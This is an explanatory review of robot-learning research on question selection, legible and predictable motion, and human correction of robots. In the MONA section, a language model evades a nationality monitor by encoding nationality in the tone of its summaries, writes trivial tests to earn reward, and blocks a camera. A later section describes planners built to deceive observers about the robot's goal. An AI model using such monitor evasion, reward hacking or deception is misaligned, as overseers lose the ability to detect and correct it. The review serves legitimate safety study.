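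Suppose the reward for a movement is the negative of the gap between its speed and the preferred speed, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If people made no mistakes, the question "4.9 or 5.1?" would be slightly better than "2 or 9?", because it would split the range of possible preferred speeds exactly in half and provide one bit, while "2 or 9?" would split it 55 to 45 and provide 0.99 bits.

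If people make realistic mistakes, someone who prefers 8 metres per second picks 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time. The robot begins with one bit of uncertainty about the answer, but 0.993 bits of that comes from the person's randomness, so the robot gains only 0.007 bits. The same person picks 9 over 2 more than 99% of the time. People who prefer something near 5.5 still find that question difficult, but averaged over the whole range of preferences, randomness accounts for only 0.24 bits. The robot gains about 0.75 bits, roughly a hundred times as much as from the first question.

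Volume removal doesn't account for this because it scores a question only by how evenly the robot expects the answers to split. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical movements gets the highest possible score. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search for questions usually stops at a more useful one.

Fifteen people tested both methods on simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 people tested them on a Fetch robot reaching around obstacles. For each task, each person answered 15 questions from each method, in a random order. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. So in this case, making the questions easier for people also improved learning.

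The researchers also have the robot stop asking questions once none of those left is worth the time or other effort it takes to answer.

The calculation depends on a model of how people choose. If someone is more easily confused than the model assumes, the robot will overestimate how much it learns from their answers. The researchers also asked participants to rank the features before they began, to encourage consistent answers. People who haven't thought about what they want may be harder to learn from.

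### Asking questions that show what the robot has learned

A robot's question can be easy to answer and still give the wrong impression of what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned to stack dishes but doesn't yet know how high to carry them. To ask about height, it might show one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The answer would be useful to the robot, but the person would probably think it still hadn't learned to stack.

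Habibian and colleagues therefore choose the question with the highest value of

information gain + λ · b(z*)

Here z* summarizes what the robot has learned. It contains the average and spread of each feature across the movements the robot might choose, given its current uncertainty. The term b(z*) is how strongly a person should believe that summary after seeing the last few questions, according to a model of how people interpret them. The weight λ sets how much b(z*) counts relative to information gain.

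In the model, people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. Suppose the dish robot is sure about stacking but expects a carrying height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. A question that shows two movements at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, both of which stack the dishes, matches this exactly. If the higher movement misses the stack by a distance of 1, the average and spread for stacking both become 0.5 instead of 0. The likelihood of a question falls exponentially with its squared distance from z*. That squared distance is now 0.5, so a robot that knows how to stack is only 61% as likely to ask this question as the first one. After three such questions, the figure is 22%. The first question lets the robot ask about height without making people doubt that it can stack.

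In simulations, people learned no more about the robot's learning from questions chosen only for information gain than from random questions. When questions were chosen only to reveal what the robot knew, the robot learned about as slowly as it did with random ones. The combined method did well on both measures. This was a favourable test, though, because the simulated people interpreted questions exactly as the robot's model assumed.

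The method also worked in small studies with real people. In one, ten people taught a robot arm to sort cups, but the researchers had secretly made it unable to learn which cup to pick up. With the combined method, people correctly recognised that the robot had learned where to put the cup but not which one to pick up. When it chose questions only for information gain, they were unsure about both.

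The same ten people then taught the arm to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. The arm was usually ready after two to four questions. With the combined method, people stopped after about six. When the robot chose questions only for information gain, they answered all twelve and couldn't tell that it had already learned the task.

As the robot learns, the information gain from each answer shrinks towards zero, so its questions increasingly serve to show what it knows. A person who notices this shift can end the session.

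These tasks involved only two or three features, and the robot could already measure each one. Habibian and colleagues expect revealing everything at once to be harder with more features. The questions also can't alert a person to something the robot doesn't measure. If the person cares about noise and the robot has no feature for it, clear questions about height and stacking could make the robot seem ready when it isn't.

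### Reinforcing only steps that make sense in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner try strange actions but changes which ones it learns to repeat. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a reward to the earlier actions that led to it, so it can reinforce a long strategy that nobody understands just because the strategy ends with a high score.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each step on only two things:

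r = r_I + r_A

r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer instead of trial and error. TAMER similarly relies on its trainer's foresight, because it doesn't add up future feedback.

One experiment used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to review invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the application based only on that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality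 was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 even though the monitor found almost nothing wrong. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then base its decision on the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change didn't affect its score. Both models received the same rewards, but under MONA the reward for the decision didn't affect how the model learned to write summaries.

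In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. On a list-sorting problem, the ordinary model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on thorough tests that it hadn't written. Both models tried this kind of cheating during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

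The third environment was a simple grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run once it detected a box going in, so an agent could get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents trained with MONA didn't use this trick, even when training started from an agent that always did, so MONA can work even after an agent has discovered the trick.

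The approval has to come from a prediction, not from the result. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model make the loan decision and used its score as the approval, the summaries began to encode nationality again. The researchers warn that a prediction market could have the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high score, and push up the approval without anyone telling the overseer why.

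MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also gain approval by making a step look more useful than it is. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but acknowledge that this could greatly restrict a highly capable system.

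MONA's main drawback is that it discards good strategies along with bad ones if the overseer can't see where they lead. Suppose a familiar first step has an immediate reward of 1 and leads to 4 more later, while a strange one has no immediate reward but leads to 10. The overseer correctly estimates the familiar step's later value at 4 but puts the strange one's at only 2. MONA favours the familiar step by 5 to 2, while ordinary training would favour the strange one by 10 to 5. MONA makes the same choice whether the 10 comes from a brilliant plan or from blocking a camera, because the overseer can't tell the two apart. In the first case it gives up half the available reward, and in the second it avoids a hack.

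Farquhar and colleagues' example of a brilliant plan is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an agent trained on their approval would probably never have learned it. Ordinary training was safe to trust in Go because the game has a perfectly defined score, but for most tasks the score is only a rough measure of what people want.

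Even so, an agent trained with MONA can outperform its overseer. The researchers prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting state, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it can pick the best next step every time, which the expert sometimes fails to do. If the overseer had perfect foresight, MONA would find the best possible policy. The performance it gives up therefore depends on how well the overseer can predict where a step will lead, and more exploration by the agent can't make up for poor predictions.

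## How do robots choose legible motion, and what does it cost them?

A robot arm doesn't need to explore if its planner can already compute a path to a cup. If the arm takes a longer path to make its goal clear, the extra distance is due to legibility alone. The effect of legibility is harder to measure when a robot learns its policy, because preferring readable actions can also change what the robot learns.

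### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, assume that people expect a robot to be efficient. Each path has a cost C, such as its length. An observer who knows the goal assigns each path a probability proportional to exp(−C), so the most predictable motion is the path to the goal with the lowest cost.

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason backwards from the motion. Say the robot started at S and has got as far as Q. The observer in this model gives each possible goal G the probability

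P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved. V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost from the start. The fraction compares the best path to G that begins the way this one did with the best path to G overall. If this would be a very wasteful way to reach G, the observer concludes that the robot is probably going somewhere else.

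Legible motion makes the true goal's probability high, and does so early. Its score is

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where the weight f(t) shrinks as the movement goes on. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the total time. Being clear at the start then counts for much more than being clear just before the hand closes on the cup.

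### An example with two cups

In a simple example, a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for a cup at (−1, 4), while another cup sits at (1, 4). Shorter paths count as better, and the observer initially thinks the two cups are equally likely to be the target.

Both cups are √17, or about 4.12, from the start, so V_G(S) is the same for both and cancels. The length of the path so far cancels too. That leaves the remaining distances, and the formula becomes

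P(true goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is how much further the hand is from the wrong cup than from the right one.

Halfway along the straight path, the hand is at (−0.5, 2). The target cup is √4.25 ≈ 2.06 away and the other cup is √6.25 = 2.5 away, so d is about 0.44 and the observer gives the target cup a probability of about 0.61.

If the hand instead goes through (−1.5, 2), the correct cup is still 2.06 away, but the wrong one is √10.25 ≈ 3.20 away. That makes d about 1.14 and the probability about 0.76. The path is 2.5 + 2.06 = 4.56 long instead of 4.12, about 11% longer.

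The detour also does better on the time-weighted score. This example uses readings from a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the movement, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and assumes that each half of the movement takes the same time. The straight path gives 0.54, 0.61 and 0.73, for a score of 0.59. The detour gives 0.61, 0.76 and 0.81, for a score of 0.69.

The robot uses more time and energy to cover the extra 11%. The detour is also less predictable. An observer who already knew which cup the robot was reaching for would consider the detour only exp(−0.44) ≈ 0.65 times as likely as the straight path. Someone who has just told the robot which cup to fetch gains nothing from the detour and may suspect a fault in the arm.

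### How far to exaggerate

A small swing is much better value than a large one:

| Halfway point | Extra path length | Probability of the true cup |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 2) | 0% | 0.61 |
| (−1, 2) | 3% | 0.70 |
| (−1.5, 2) | 11% | 0.76 |
| (−3, 2) | 56% | 0.84 |
| (−5, 2) | 139% | 0.86 |

The probability can't exceed 0.88, because the cups are 2 apart and the hand can be at most 2 farther from one than from the other. But a wider swing always raises the probability, so a robot that optimizes only for it always has a reason to swing wider.

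Dragan and Srinivasa prove a similar result for a cost based on squared speed. With two goals, moving the path further from the wrong one always improves the score, so the motion can become arbitrarily unpredictable. The observer in the formula only compares goals. A real person who sees an arm heading for the wall may decide that it is broken or that it isn't reaching for either cup, and the formula doesn't account for these conclusions.

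They address this by limiting the cost of the path, C(path) ≤ β. With β at 4.3 in the two-cup example, the hand could go through (−1, 2) but not through (−1.5, 2). In their experiments with people, viewers were less confident about the goal when the limit was very loose, which supports having one.

The planner starts with the lowest-cost path and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that most improves the legibility score. Once the path reaches the cost limit β, each shift is the same as one that improves legibility − λC, with λ just large enough to keep the cost at β. So in any one scene, a limit and a weight have much the same effect. When the scene changes, a limit still fixes the highest cost in advance, while a fixed weight lets the cost rise wherever exaggeration improves legibility enough to outweigh it.

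Some scenes require much more exaggeration than others. The robot has to swing wider if the two goals are close together. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour. Dragan and Srinivasa found that when there is an obstacle in the way, the legible path could pass much closer to it than people would expect, a risk that path length alone doesn't measure.

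### The numbers depend on the assumed observer

The 0.61 and 0.76 describe an imaginary observer, and small changes to that observer move them a long way.

| Assumed observer | Straight path, halfway | Detour, halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Expects short paths, as above | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Same, but the scene is a tenth of the size | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Same, but starts out 80% sure of the wrong cup | 0.28 | 0.44 |
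| Same, but sees a third cup at (−3, 4) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Expects low squared speed | 0.88 | over 0.99 |

The formula treats each unit of wasted distance as a fixed amount of evidence, so in the smaller scene the observer learns almost nothing from either path. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres would make the observer a hundred times as sensitive to the same wasted distance. Finding the right scale requires testing it on people.

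The last row uses the squared-speed cost. If the whole movement takes one unit of time and half of it is left, the minimum cost of covering a remaining distance D is D². The observer therefore compares 4.25 with 6.25 on the straight path and 4.25 with 10.25 on the detour. This observer hardly needs the detour, which is also more costly by this measure, at 24% extra.

The third cup causes the most trouble because the point (−1.5, 2) on the detour lies exactly on the straight line from the start to that cup at (−3, 4). The detour therefore looks like an efficient reach for the third cup, and the observer assigns that cup a probability of 0.54 and the true one only 0.35. The robot would have been clearer if it had gone straight to the true cup.

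Legibility also depends on where the person sits. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods assumed an observer who sees everything. Someone looking along the line through the two cups would barely see a swing to the side, so they would learn almost nothing from the robot travelling 11% further.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, call the assumption that the person and robot share a cost function "convenient but restrictive". They propose using data to estimate what people expect instead. People would demonstrate how they think the robot should move, and a model fitted to the demonstrations would give each path a probability. A second model would estimate how likely people are to let the robot follow a path without stepping in, and the designer would multiply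 the two estimates. The proposal still needs an experiment to show that the estimates match what people anticipate.

This would help most with complicated robots. Straight lines are a reasonable guess at how people expect a dot to move on a screen, but Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that they don't know what people expect from an arm with seven joints. They also raise the possibility that people could instead get used to how the robot moves, until they expect the motion its cost function produces.

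### Adjusting a policy after training

Many learned policies don't head for a goal at all. A robot vacuum just keeps collecting dirt. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy regularization for legible behavior*, therefore define a policy as legible if an observer can tell it apart from a set of other policies. The agent first learns the policies in the ordinary way, which gives it an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action. It then chooses actions by an adjusted estimate:

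Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · ln P(true policy | s, a)

P is the probability that a simulated observer would assign to the agent's real policy after seeing the agent take action a in state s. Its logarithm is never above zero, so the second term penalizes actions that other policies would also take. The weight α scales the penalty.

Suppose the best action has an estimate of 10 but leaves the observer only 30% sure of the right policy, while another has an estimate of 9.5 and makes the observer 80% sure. With α at 1, the adjusted estimates are 8.8 and 9.3, so the agent takes the second, clearer action. With α at 0.1, they are 9.9 and 9.5, so it takes the first. The agent switches to the clearer action when α rises above about 0.51.

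Persiani and Hellström tested this in simulated tunnels with coloured patches. The agent earned a point for each cell of its own colour. It lost 10 points if it hit an obstacle, which also ended the run. It had a policy for each of four colours, and the observer had to work out which one it was following. These are results for three values of α:

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's average probability for the true policy | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
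| Share of the available reward collected | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Runs finished without a crash | 99% | 95% | 87% |

With α at 1, the agent gave up about 5% of its reward, and the observer's probability rose by 60%. Most of the gain came from steering around patches of other colours, which a human viewer would probably also find informative. Raising α to 5 added very little to the gain. At that weight, an action that leaves the observer's probability at 25%, the same as a random guess among four colours, carries a penalty of 6.9 points. This is close to the 10-point penalty for hitting an obstacle, so the agent can start accepting one penalty to avoid the other.

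The paper describes the losses as noticeable only at high values of α. That is fair for reward but somewhat understates the crashes, because even at an α of 0.1 the success rate fell from 99% to 95%, which is about ten crashes instead of two over 200 runs. For a physical robot, the extra crashes could easily matter more than the lost reward.

The legibility figures also come from the observer model that the agent was optimising against. They show that the adjustment does what its formula is meant to do. How much clearer the agent became to real observers depends on whether they reason like the simulated one, which judged each action without considering earlier ones.

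### Doing what people expect

The robot makes its goal clearer by taking an unexpected detour around the cups. In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang instead want the robot to do what people expect. Their observer already knows the goal, as with predictable motion, but may be wrong about how the world works, so the expected behaviour can be quite different from the efficient one.

The robot maximises

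expected return − λ · D(robot's behaviour ‖ expected behaviour)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For each course of action, the probability that the robot takes it is divided by the probability the person assigned to it. D is the average of the log of this ratio, weighted by how likely the robot is to take each course of action.

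A robot can take a short route past a pit or a long way around, and the person expects the long way with 90% probability. If the robot always takes the short route, D is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30, and if it always takes the long way, D is ln(1/0.9) = 0.11. With λ at 2, meeting the expectation is worth about 4.4 points of reward. The best policy takes each route with a probability proportional to the probability the person gives it times exp(return/λ). If the long way earns 2 points less reward than the short route, the robot takes it 77% of the time. If it earns 10 points less, the robot takes it 6% of the time.

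No one can write down what a person expects in every state, so Gong and Zhang learn it. They show people pairs of short clips and ask which one is closer to what they would expect. A model like the Bradley–Terry one used in RLHF turns the answers into a score u(s, a), and the training reward becomes

r(s, a) + λ · (u(s, a) + entropy of the next state + entropy of the policy)

The two entropy terms come from the divergence. The policy's entropy works as an ordinary exploration bonus. The other term rewards the robot for going where the outcomes of its actions are more random. Its choices make less difference there, so its behaviour is less likely to stand out from what the person expected.

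Gong and Zhang tested the method on four simulated maps with simulated people. A learner gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a pit. Compared with a learner trained only on the task, theirs earned 2.0%, 1.7% and 1.0% less on three of the maps and 2.5% more on the fourth. A second aim can't raise the best possible return, so the gain on the fourth map presumably comes from how well each learner happened to train.

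Two of the maps show how the trade-off works. The simulated person believed that the robot would slip on ice but could cope with sand. In the first map, the robot could cross ice well but would get stuck in sand, so it took the icy road, contrary to the person's expectation. In the second, it could also cross sand, though a little less efficiently, and it took the sandy road because the person expected it to. Policy shaping, which multiplies the probabilities from two sources, failed badly on the first map. If one source prefers an action by 90 to 10 and the other rejects it by 90 to 10, their product is an even split, which gives the robot no basis for choosing.

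These small losses depend on λ, which the researchers tuned by hand to between 2.0 and 2.8, and on how wrong the person's expectations are. In a driving simulation, 12 of 14 participants expected braking to work well on a sleety road, where it worked poorly. A policy trained only on such expectations braked and came dangerously close to the car in front. The policy from Explicable Policy Search braked first and then changed lanes, and a new group of participants gave it the highest ratings.

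Going along with a person's mistake has a less visible drawback, because it can reinforce the mistake. On two of the maps, the person wrongly thought that going near the pit made the robot more likely to fall in, and the robot took a detour to suit them. That detour would give anyone watching one more reason to hold the wrong belief. Gong and Zhang assume that the person's beliefs don't easily change while they watch, so their calculation leaves this out.

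### Diffusion policies with adjustable legibility

Newer robot policies often learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it step by step until what remains is a movement like those in the demonstrations. A designer can make the movement legible by steering the noise removal. Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 method, steers the movement away from the wrong goal, and a manually tuned weight sets how strongly it does so.

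Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, point out that exaggerated motion is wasteful when the goal is already obvious. They train an ordinary diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations, freeze it, and add two small networks. One learns from the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other from the most efficient fifth. To choose between them, the method draws an ellipse around the robot's route to its goal. If another goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot moves legibly. Otherwise it moves efficiently. The trade-off depends on which demonstrations the designer picks and how large the ellipse is, not on a weight in a formula.

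In simulation, a robot arm reached for one of two blocks and a small wheeled robot drove to one of two places in a room. These are the efficiency scores:

| Task and scene | Ordinary diffusion policy | Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | Legibility Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, ambiguous | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Reaching, clear | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Driving, ambiguous | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
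| Driving, clear | 0.61 | 0.85 | −0.07 |

Each score is one over the path length, rescaled so that the longest demonstration gets 0 and the shortest gets 1, and is not a percentage. A negative score means the average path was longer than any demonstration. All the methods reached the goal more than 98% of the time, so the drawback was longer paths, not failures.

Switching legibility off in clear scenes avoids most of the waste. But the improvement over the ordinary policy is partly because many demonstrations deliberately followed curved paths, which the ordinary policy learned to imitate too.

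This comparison measures legibility by adding up the robot's distance from the wrong goal, with more weight on the early part of the path. The measure doesn't include an observer, so a robot can score well just by keeping away from the wrong goal. In the two-cup example, moving the halfway point from (−1.5, 2) to (−5, 2) nearly doubles the distance from the wrong cup but raises the observer's probability only from 0.76 to 0.86. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues leave tests with human observers to future work.

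*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) does use an observer, but a simpler one than in Dragan's work. Its estimate depends only on where the hand is, not on how it got there. It assumes that a robot heading for a goal is most likely to be near that goal, with the probability falling off in a bell curve. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, this observer gives the true cup a probability of 0.73 halfway along the straight path and 0.95 halfway along the detour.

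The researchers generated many different curved paths, ranked them by legibility, and gave each one a label from −1 for the most ambiguous to 1 for the most legible. The diffusion model learns to produce a path that matches a given label, so someone can adjust the trade-off while the robot is in use. A label of 0 marks only the middle of the ranking, so its path need not be the shortest, although the researchers describe it as the most predictable setting.

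At the most legible setting, the method matched Legibility Diffuser on both of the paper's measures of legibility and reached the goal every time. The paper doesn't report path lengths, so we can't tell how much distance a more legible setting adds.

### What a legible learner doesn't try

Longer paths and surprised observers are drawbacks that anyone can see once the robot moves. A learner that avoids certain states during training can also miss something useful there, and its behaviour never shows what it missed. None of these experiments measures that loss.

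With some of these methods, there is little loss of exploration to measure. A planner with a complete map has nothing to discover. Persiani and Hellström add their penalty after training, so it doesn't affect how the agent explores. The diffusion policies don't explore, and are limited by their demonstrations. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues note that their robot is unlikely to move more legibly than the best examples it has seen.

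Explicable Policy Search is different because it includes the person's expectations in the reward while the robot is learning. Gong and Zhang observe that this encourages the robot to avoid states where it would act unexpectedly or where the person is wrong about how the world works. The robot may well have the most to learn in those states. On the map with the icy road, a robot that kept off the ice because nobody expected it there would never have learned that it could cross. Their robot did learn this, which is encouraging, but the map was small and the goal was worth 100 points.

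A strong preference for legibility could greatly reduce how often a learner tries unclear actions. If Persiani and Hellström's penalty were applied during training instead, to a learner that uses Boltzmann sampling with τ = 1, each action's usual weight would be multiplied by P^α, where P is the probability the observer assigns to the right policy. Suppose two actions have the same estimated value, but one makes the observer 90% sure of the right policy and the other only 10% sure. Without the penalty, the learner tries each action half the time. With α = 1, it tries the unclear action 10% of the time, and with α = 2, about 1% of the time. If the unclear action is much better, the learner will take a long time to discover this.

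Adding legibility after training avoids this, but then nobody can easily follow the robot while it learns. Letting a robot explore overnight and act greedily in the morning involves the same trade-off. A researcher could measure how much including legibility during training impairs learning by training one agent with the legibility term and one without it, then switching the term off for both and comparing their performance. Any remaining gap would come from what the first agent failed to learn.

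### Using the same model to mislead

Dragan's formula for legible motion produces honest motion only because it includes the robot's true goal. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) uses the same model of the observer but has the robot minimise the probability that the observer assigns to the robot's true goal.

They first asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot. In 67% of cases, people exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal. Less often, they switched back and forth between goals or kept the goal ambiguous for as long as possible. The planner can produce all three strategies with small changes to what it optimises. It exaggerates by maximising the probability of a decoy goal, switches by changing which goal it conveys over time, and stays ambiguous by minimising the difference between the two goals' probabilities.

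In the two-cup example, a robot that wants the left cup could mislead the observer by sending its hand through (1.5, 2). Halfway there, the observer would give the wrong cup a probability of 0.76, the same probability they would give the correct cup if the robot took the legible detour. The misleading path is 38% longer than the straight one, and in this scene it is also longer than the legible detour. To hide its goal instead, the robot could send its hand through (0, 2), which leaves the observer at 50–50 halfway and makes the path only 3% longer than the straight one.

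The deceptive paths fooled people, and the planner did almost as well as the animator. When the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly, the strategy that had been most effective in a single encounter stopped working. But some people found innocent explanations for what the robot did, because they didn't believe it could deceive on purpose. An overseer who thinks that way may not become suspicious even after being misled.

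The dial that Shi and colleagues built can also make the robot's goal clear, at a setting of 1, or conceal it, at −1. The person watching can't see the setting.

A robot can also mislead people by accident, even when its formula uses its true goal. If its model includes two cups but the person sees three, the planner will choose the detour and calculate that the person is 76% sure of the right cup. With all three cups included, the same calculation shows that the person is only 35% sure of it and thinks the robot is probably reaching for the third. The designer can catch such errors by asking people which goal they inferred and comparing their answers with the true goal.

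## Do people supervise a robot better when its motion is legible?

People usually guess a robot's goal sooner when its motion is legible, at least in simple scenes. But a supervisor also has to decide whether to step in, and the main experiment on that decision found no significant effect of legibility on its accuracy.

### Guessing the goal

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching for one of two objects that were close together. Some of them stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right one scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two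 types of motion was statistically significant, but the type of motion explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

The other participants rated how well each movement matched what they had expected. The predictable path scored higher for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and each gave a different answer. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought HERB would push against that object for support. If observers disagree this much, no single cost function can describe what they all expect.

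A second experiment, with 320 people, varied how much the dot exaggerated its path. The amount of exaggeration explained about 20% of the variation in scores, which rose up to a moderate level of exaggeration and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were less confident after the most exaggerated path than after the moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

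In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested 18 people in person. A robot fetched one of four coloured cups while the participant gathered the matching tea ingredients. When the possible cups were close together, people recognised the goal 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference. Even with the close cups, people didn't finish the order significantly sooner, partly because some looked back at the robot to check their guess.

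The same people also worked with a robot whose planner searched for a path by random sampling. The researchers picked the least legible of a small set of its paths, so the arm twisted about on its way to the cup. The twisting had no purpose, but several participants thought the robot was searching, was playing with them or had tricked them. A robot that was exploring could easily give the same impression.

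Legible motion helps most early in a movement. In *Legibot*, Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024) showed 132 people online videos of a simulated restaurant robot approaching one of two customers. After each of the first three quarters of the path, participants guessed which customer the robot was approaching. They were right more often with the legible planner after the first two quarters, but not after the third, when an ordinary path had also become fairly clear.

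A crowded table makes it harder to tell which object a robot is reaching for. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched real Baxter robots reach for one of five spaced-out objects or one of 20 bunched together. The researchers compared two planners designed to be legible, an older one and a new one that steers the arm away from other objects. People's guesses were further off in the clutter with both planners. The new planner beat the older one in the clutter but not on the tidy table. The study had no ordinary planner, so it can't show whether legible motion still beats a plain reach when there are 20 objects. Many participants asked for smoother movements, and many of those recommended straight lines.

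A high legibility score also doesn't guarantee that people will understand the robot. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) applied ten scoring formulas from the literature to eight hand-designed reaches and compared the scores with the guesses of 640 people who saw a quarter, half, three quarters and all of a reach. The correlations were around 0.5 in size. Even that may overstate how well the formulas measure legibility, because people guess better as the arm gets closer to the object, so a formula that only measured progress would also do fairly well. Some formulas had a negative correlation because they penalised long paths more than they rewarded clear ones.

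In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated reaches, each from one of three angles. The angle changed how often they guessed correctly, but most of the formulas ignore the observer's position. Dragan's formula ranked the two reaches in the wrong order, though two reaches are only weak evidence against it.

### Deciding when to correct a robot

In all these studies, people only had to work out where the robot was going. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 trials and could take hold of the arm at any point and guide it to the right place.

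The researchers varied the robot's ability and the way its arm moved, which made six combinations with ten people in each. A strong robot would have succeeded in 75% of its trials without help, and a weak one in 25%. When a robot was going to fail, it was equally likely to head for a hole of the wrong colour or for a point near the right hole but not in any hole. The arm's motion was predictable, legible or illegible. Illegible motion started towards places where the arm wasn't going.

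The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn a bonus for each success. In fact the arm followed preset paths, and everyone got the full bonus.

Legibility had no significant effect on how often people missed a necessary correction or made an unnecessary one. It didn't make them act sooner either. With the strong robot, people stepped in with 16% of the path left when the motion was legible and 14% when it was predictable. With the weak robot, they stepped in with 4% to 5% left in both cases.

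Ten people per combination is a small sample, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Any benefit was also likely to be small in this task, because the participants already knew where each shape belonged and half of the failures were near misses. A clear path to a point just beside the red hole looks much like a clear path to the red hole. Legible motion should mainly help people notice when the arm is heading for the wrong colour.

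People also waited so long that an early clue was of little use. In the restaurant videos, the advantage of legible motion had gone by the third quarter of the path. Wang's participants typically stepped in after the robot had completed 84% to 96% of its path. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports the same habit in 3,585 corrections from 120 people using this set-up, many of whom waited until the end. The researchers trained a model to use seven features of the motion to predict when people would step in, then removed one feature at a time. They don't single out legibility as a feature that made a difference.

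Legibility may matter more when waiting is dangerous. A supervisor can let a robot arm hover over the wrong hole before nudging it to the right one, but can't wait until a robot has nearly poured boiling water on someone.

The 2025 experiment did find one significant effect of legibility. With the weak robot, people who pushed harder or longer tended to place the shape slightly more precisely when the motion was predictable (a correlation of 0.18), but not when it was legible (0.01). The researchers therefore suggest predictable motion for weak robots. The evidence is thin because the result wouldn't remain significant after adjusting for all eleven comparisons they list. The weaker correlation also doesn't mean that people's corrections were less precise when the motion was legible.

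### Do people correct a competent robot differently?

Wang and colleagues report that people overlooked a smaller share of the strong robot's mistakes than of the weak robot's. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust the strong robot. People failed to correct 11.3% of the weak robot's failures but only 2.8% of the strong robot's. They made unnecessary corrections in 2.0% of the weak robot's intended successes and 9.8% of the strong robot's.

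The researchers' explanation is that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at any sign of trouble, but give a weak robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

However, these rates conflict with other numbers in the same paper. The 30 people with the weak robot saw 1,440 intended failures and 480 intended successes. If they missed 11.3% of the failures and corrected 2.0% of the successes, they left about 162 failures and 470 successes uncorrected. Failures would then make up about 26% of the uncorrected trials, but the paper reports 4.1%. The rates also imply about 1,287 corrections of the weak robot, while the paper reports 1,411.

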